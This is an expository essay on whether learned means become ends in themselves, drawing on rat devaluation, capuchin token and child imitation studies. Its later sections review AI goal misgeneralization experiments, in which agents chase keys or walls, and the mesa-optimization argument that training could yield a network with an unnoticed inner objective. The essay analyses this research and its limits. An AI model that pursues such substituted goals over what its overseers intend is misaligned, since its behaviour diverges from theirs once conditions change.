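Curiosity was a serious problem for Hull's theory. Rats will cross an electrified grid to explore a new place, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Animals will also learn other behaviour when the reward is a chance to explore. The early appearance and persistence of exploration, described earlier, suggest that animals inherit the motive, though Hull could have called it acquired.

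This evidence counts against Hull but doesn't support Allport, because if curiosity is an inherited reward, it was never a means that the animal learned to use. The evidence also suggests a different explanation for why the sailor misses the sea. Life at sea may have offered him novelty and company, which people seem to enjoy without learning to. He would then be missing primary rewards that he happened to discover while earning a living.

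### Rats that work for food they no longer want

Devaluation experiments test the issue more directly. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes one by Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then let some of them eat until they were full and gave all the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials.

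If the experiment had ended before the food came back, the full rats would have seemed to press from habit, or to want the food regardless of hunger. The simpler explanation is that they had only ever eaten this food when hungry, and had to taste it when full to learn that it was worth less to them then. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. The rats were pressing to get the food, but they were wrong about its value.

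Animals can adjust at once if they have already had that experience. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports an experiment in which rats had two levers that earned two different foods, and ate one of the foods until they had had enough of it. For the next five minutes neither lever produced anything, yet the rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten, which suggests that their pressing depended on how much they currently wanted each food.

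Habits are hard to identify because an animal can be indifferent to the outcome of an action either from long practice or from having learned too little. Lever pressing usually stops depending on the value of the food after long training. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of rats for 2, 8 or 16 days and then gave them an hour to fill up on either the food they had worked for or ordinary chow. Which food they had eaten affected their lever pressing only in the 8-day group. The rats with 16 days of training fit the usual account of habit. Those with two days can hardly have formed a habit by repetition, and may not yet have learned which action led to which result.

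### Working for the signal alone

The best evidence for a new end in animals comes from an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, which Rigoli also describes. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill and puts them off the taste. Finally, the rats got a lever that switched on the cue but delivered no sugar water. They pressed it to see the cue, even though they no longer wanted the sugar water it predicted.

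An old habit cannot explain this, because the rats had never used the lever to get sugar water and had to learn a new action to produce the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end, something valuable apart from what it led to. Burke and colleagues later supported the finding and examined the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. It seems to matter when a rat wants a cue because of the food that follows, but not when it wants the cue itself. The two kinds of value may therefore depend partly on different circuits.

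However, the learner in the table would behave the same way. The illness happened without the cue, so the cue kept its stored value until the rats had seen it often enough without any reward. Rigoli accepts that the value is stored in this way, and that conditioned reinforcers lose their power when animals repeatedly meet them without the original reward. The cue did meet the definition of a final end during the test, but its value would fade without reward, whereas Allport's sailor should still long for the sea after years of getting nothing else from it.

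A longer chain further loosens the connection with the original reward. In an experiment by Robert Rescorla, animals learned that a light predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the light. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone, apparently because the light still made them think of food, while the tone had only ever led to the light. This suggests that values can survive best at the start of a long chain, furthest from the reward they came from. But the experiment only showed that the animals reacted to the tone, and nobody has tested whether they would work to hear it.

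Whether a signal keeps its attraction also depends partly on the animal, even after the same training. Some rats, known as sign-trackers, approach a lever that signals food more than they approach the food cup. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, researchers made some rats ill after they ate the food in their home cages. The illness made no reliable difference to how much sign-trackers approached, but among rats that were not sign-trackers, those made ill approached less than those whose food had not been paired with illness.

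It isn't clear how completely extinction removes an acquired value. An animal that has stopped responding to a signal in one cage may respond again in another cage, or in the same cage after some time. Rigoli suggests that acquired ends could return in this way, but researchers have not tested this. Occasional reward is a simpler way to preserve them. If food follows the click one time in five, the click's value in the example settles at around 0.2. Money keeps buying things, so a person who seems to want it for its own sake may never have gone through extinction.

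### Tokens and borrowed goals

Tokens are a simple kind of money for animals. *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)* describes how five capuchins learned to trade green chips, black plastic tubes and brass hooks for three different foods. An experimenter put 12 tokens of one kind in a monkey's compartment, held out a hand and said "give me". The monkey got food when it placed a token in the hand.

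Not all monkeys are good at using tokens. *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* summarizes earlier work in which only the females in one group of capuchins could use different tokens for better and worse food, and only to a degree. Some capuchins and chimpanzees could work out the combined value of several tokens, but other monkeys failed to plan ahead to get the most food for theirs.

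A monkey that trades a token for food is treating the token as a means, since it would keep the token if it valued it more than the food. To find out whether tokens can become ends, an experimenter would have to permanently stop exchanging them for food and see whether monkeys still worked to collect them.

Rigoli proposes that people can also acquire ends by copying what others pursue, without receiving any reward. In an experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek, children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer, which at first did not improve their performance. After they watched other children receive discs, their performance improved when they earned discs themselves. Rigoli considers such experiments the best evidence for this kind of learning, because the children had never exchanged a disc for anything. But they may have wanted discs in order to be like the other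 children, or assumed that discs must be useful because others were getting them.

Other evidence is weaker. Adults are more likely to choose a symbol after watching someone else choose it, but when the symbols lead to money, the adults may just be learning which symbol pays. In another study, people who read about someone trying to earn money pursued money more themselves, but only if they already cared about it. The reading seems to have activated a goal they already had, and Rigoli says this result counts, if anything, against the proposal.

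Rigoli argues that evolution would allow acquired ends because planning every action back to food or safety takes too much computation. It is easier to want something that is nearly always useful. This resembles the case for subgoals in general and has the same weakness, since the shortcut misleads the animal when the thing stops being useful. The adult brain doesn't seem to treat every subgoal as an end in itself. In the delivery game described earlier, people's brains reacted when the package moved further away, but the players didn't choose nearer packages just to pick them up sooner.

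### An agent that collects too many keys

Researchers can more easily control what a learner has experienced when it is an artificial agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), an agent explores mazes that contain keys and locked chests. Each chest uses up one key, and the agent earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

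One interpretation is that the agent had come to value keys. Another is that it had learned a rule, "if you see a key, get it", which had always worked before. The correct rule is only slightly more complicated, since it adds the condition that the agent has fewer keys than there are chests left. But the agent had almost no reason to learn that condition, because keys were always scarce in training.

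The mazes were different every time, so the agent cannot have been repeating a fixed series of movements. It steered towards keys by whatever route was available, and in that sense keys were end-states for it. But the game displays the keys the agent has collected in a corner of the screen, and sometimes the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach those. This mistake fits a crude rule better than a desire to own keys.

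Another of the team's experiments shows why it is risky to talk about what such an agent "values". In CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always next to a wall at the right end of the level. One part of the agent chose actions, and another estimated the value of each situation to help train the first. When the researchers later made the wall passable, the estimated value was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The part that chose actions had learned to go right, and the part that estimated value had learned something like "be at the wall", so neither had learned the goal of reaching the coin.

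Langosco and colleagues say that other objectives could explain the behaviour they saw, and don't claim that the agents search for ways to satisfy an inner goal. A simpler reason not to call the keys a lasting final end is that the agent could not learn in the new mazes, so the keys could not lose their value. Like the rats working for the cue, it acted on a value, or a rule, that experience had not yet corrected.

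### What later tests add

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how much experience is enough to correct a misgeneralized goal. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, but a small share had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, the agent kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of the mazes had more keys than chests. In a different task, an agent had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish. Placing the cheese away from the dish in about 1% of training cases was enough to stop the agent going for the dish instead.

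A few corrective examples may not stop an agent from valuing a subgoal that nearly always helps, because rare failures barely lower its average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and chasing keys is harmful in 1% of mazes. Even if the agent scores 0 in all of those mazes when it could have scored 1, its average falls by only 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore leave the mistake in place.

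The team also tried methods that look for mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train it more often on those. When the program could calculate the best score exactly, the most flexible method worked even if only one in 100,000 of the original mazes had surplus keys. The same method did worse on keys and chests than standard training when the program had to estimate the best score from the agent's own experience. An agent that chases keys seldom scores high where chests are rare, so the program has little evidence that a better score is possible.

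Agents can also keep an earlier goal through later training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze. Twelve learned one target, and the other 96 learned one target and then another. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

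To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B was

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If object A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, an agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had something like an order of preference, although their training had not required one.

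Features of the first target stayed attractive after the second stage of training, even if the second target didn't have them. When the two targets shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, while the second target's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. Animals show a similar effect. If they have already learned that one signal predicts food, they learn little about a second signal that appears with it.

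This persistence is real, but it is weaker evidence for Allport's view than it may appear. The first target did not appear during the second stage, so these 108 agents never learned that reaching it no longer earned a reward. Each target had also earned a reward directly, so none had started out as a means to another goal. A closer test would train an agent on scarce keys, continue its training for a long time in mazes where keys are useless, and then check whether any preference for keys remains.

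The results also depend on details that should not matter if a general principle explained them. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

### When a means is easier to repeat than the end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that treating a means as an end can completely ruin a system's behaviour. They study cases where designers put the wrong rewards into a system, but the arithmetic is the same wherever the extra reward for the means comes from.

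Their example has three states. An agent usually spends a long time in an ordinary state, where it earns nothing. It can then move to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step, and from there to the goal, where it earns a large reward before returning to the ordinary state. If the goal is worth 20 points and the ordinary state lasts 98 steps on average, a full cycle takes an average of 100 steps and earns 19 points.

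Now suppose the agent mistakenly receives 0.3 points per step in the intermediate state instead of losing 1. This reward is only 1.5% of the reward for the goal, but the agent now gets more by staying in the intermediate state (30 points per 100 steps) than by continuing to the goal (20.3), so it stays. By the original measure, it loses 100 points every 100 steps, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that the example depends on. The goal must be valuable but rarely available, and the agent must be able to repeat the means as often as it likes. Keys pose less of this risk because the agent can collect each one only once. A correctable hint, like the one in Dayan's account of taste, also avoids the problem because it enters the prediction error as a difference between its values in two states. It therefore adds nothing while the agent stays where it is,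 and its gains and losses cancel over any round trip.

### Objectives inside a trained system

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered the possibility that training might produce a network that itself searches through possible plans for those that score highest on some objective stored inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. A system that produces good results without this kind of search doesn't qualify. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so.

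Training adjusts the network's settings, θ, to increase the score O_base that its behaviour earns. If the network is a mesa-optimizer, it chooses that behaviour by its own objective, O_mesa:

θ* = the θ whose policy π_θ earns the highest O_base, where π_θ = the policy that scores highest on O_mesa

Training scores only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between inner objectives that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose that training rewards light from a lamp, and that pressing a button always turns the lamp on and nothing else does. A system that wants light and one that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can. The second system would have turned a means into an end, and nobody would notice until someone disconnected the lamp or provided another way to switch it on.

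Training might even favour such a substitute, because a system that directly wants a useful nearer result avoids the computation that Rigoli describes. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To have a reason to avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later. The saving in computation depends on a fairly stable connection between the nearer result and the distant one.

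By this argument, a learned subgoal could become an end in itself, but the experiments with keys don't show that this has happened, because a network can head for keys without comparing plans. The Sokoban network does form and revise plans, but training directly rewarded the end-states it plans for.

Human evolution is the best-known comparison. Natural selection favoured people who left more surviving offspring, yet it produced people who want food, company and sex, and who sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call the comparison only "an evocative analogy" and say it wouldn't survive close scrutiny.

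Natural selection changes DNA, which can specify a brain only indirectly and in compressed form, whereas training changes each connection of a network. Early humans also had no way of finding out about genes, so they could have wanted to spread them only if they had inherited a detailed concept of genes, with nothing in their experience to support it. A trained network may receive much better information about what its training rewards.

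Another objection is that the comparison matches the wrong processes. Evolution supplied rewards and a way of learning, and each person then acquired particular goals over a lifetime. An agent that learns from a fixed reward is therefore more like a person than a species, and evolution is more like the designer who chooses the reward. On this view, the difference between human desires and fitness need not be a failure of learning. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent with a short life achieved higher fitness when its reward differed from fitness.

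The human case proves that a process that selects for one result can produce creatures that pursue others, but we can infer little from it about how often training a network will do the same. It also concerns a different route to new ends from the one Allport had in mind, in which something learned as a means is later pursued for its own sake. Babies like sweet food from the start, rather than first learning to like it as a means to having grandchildren.
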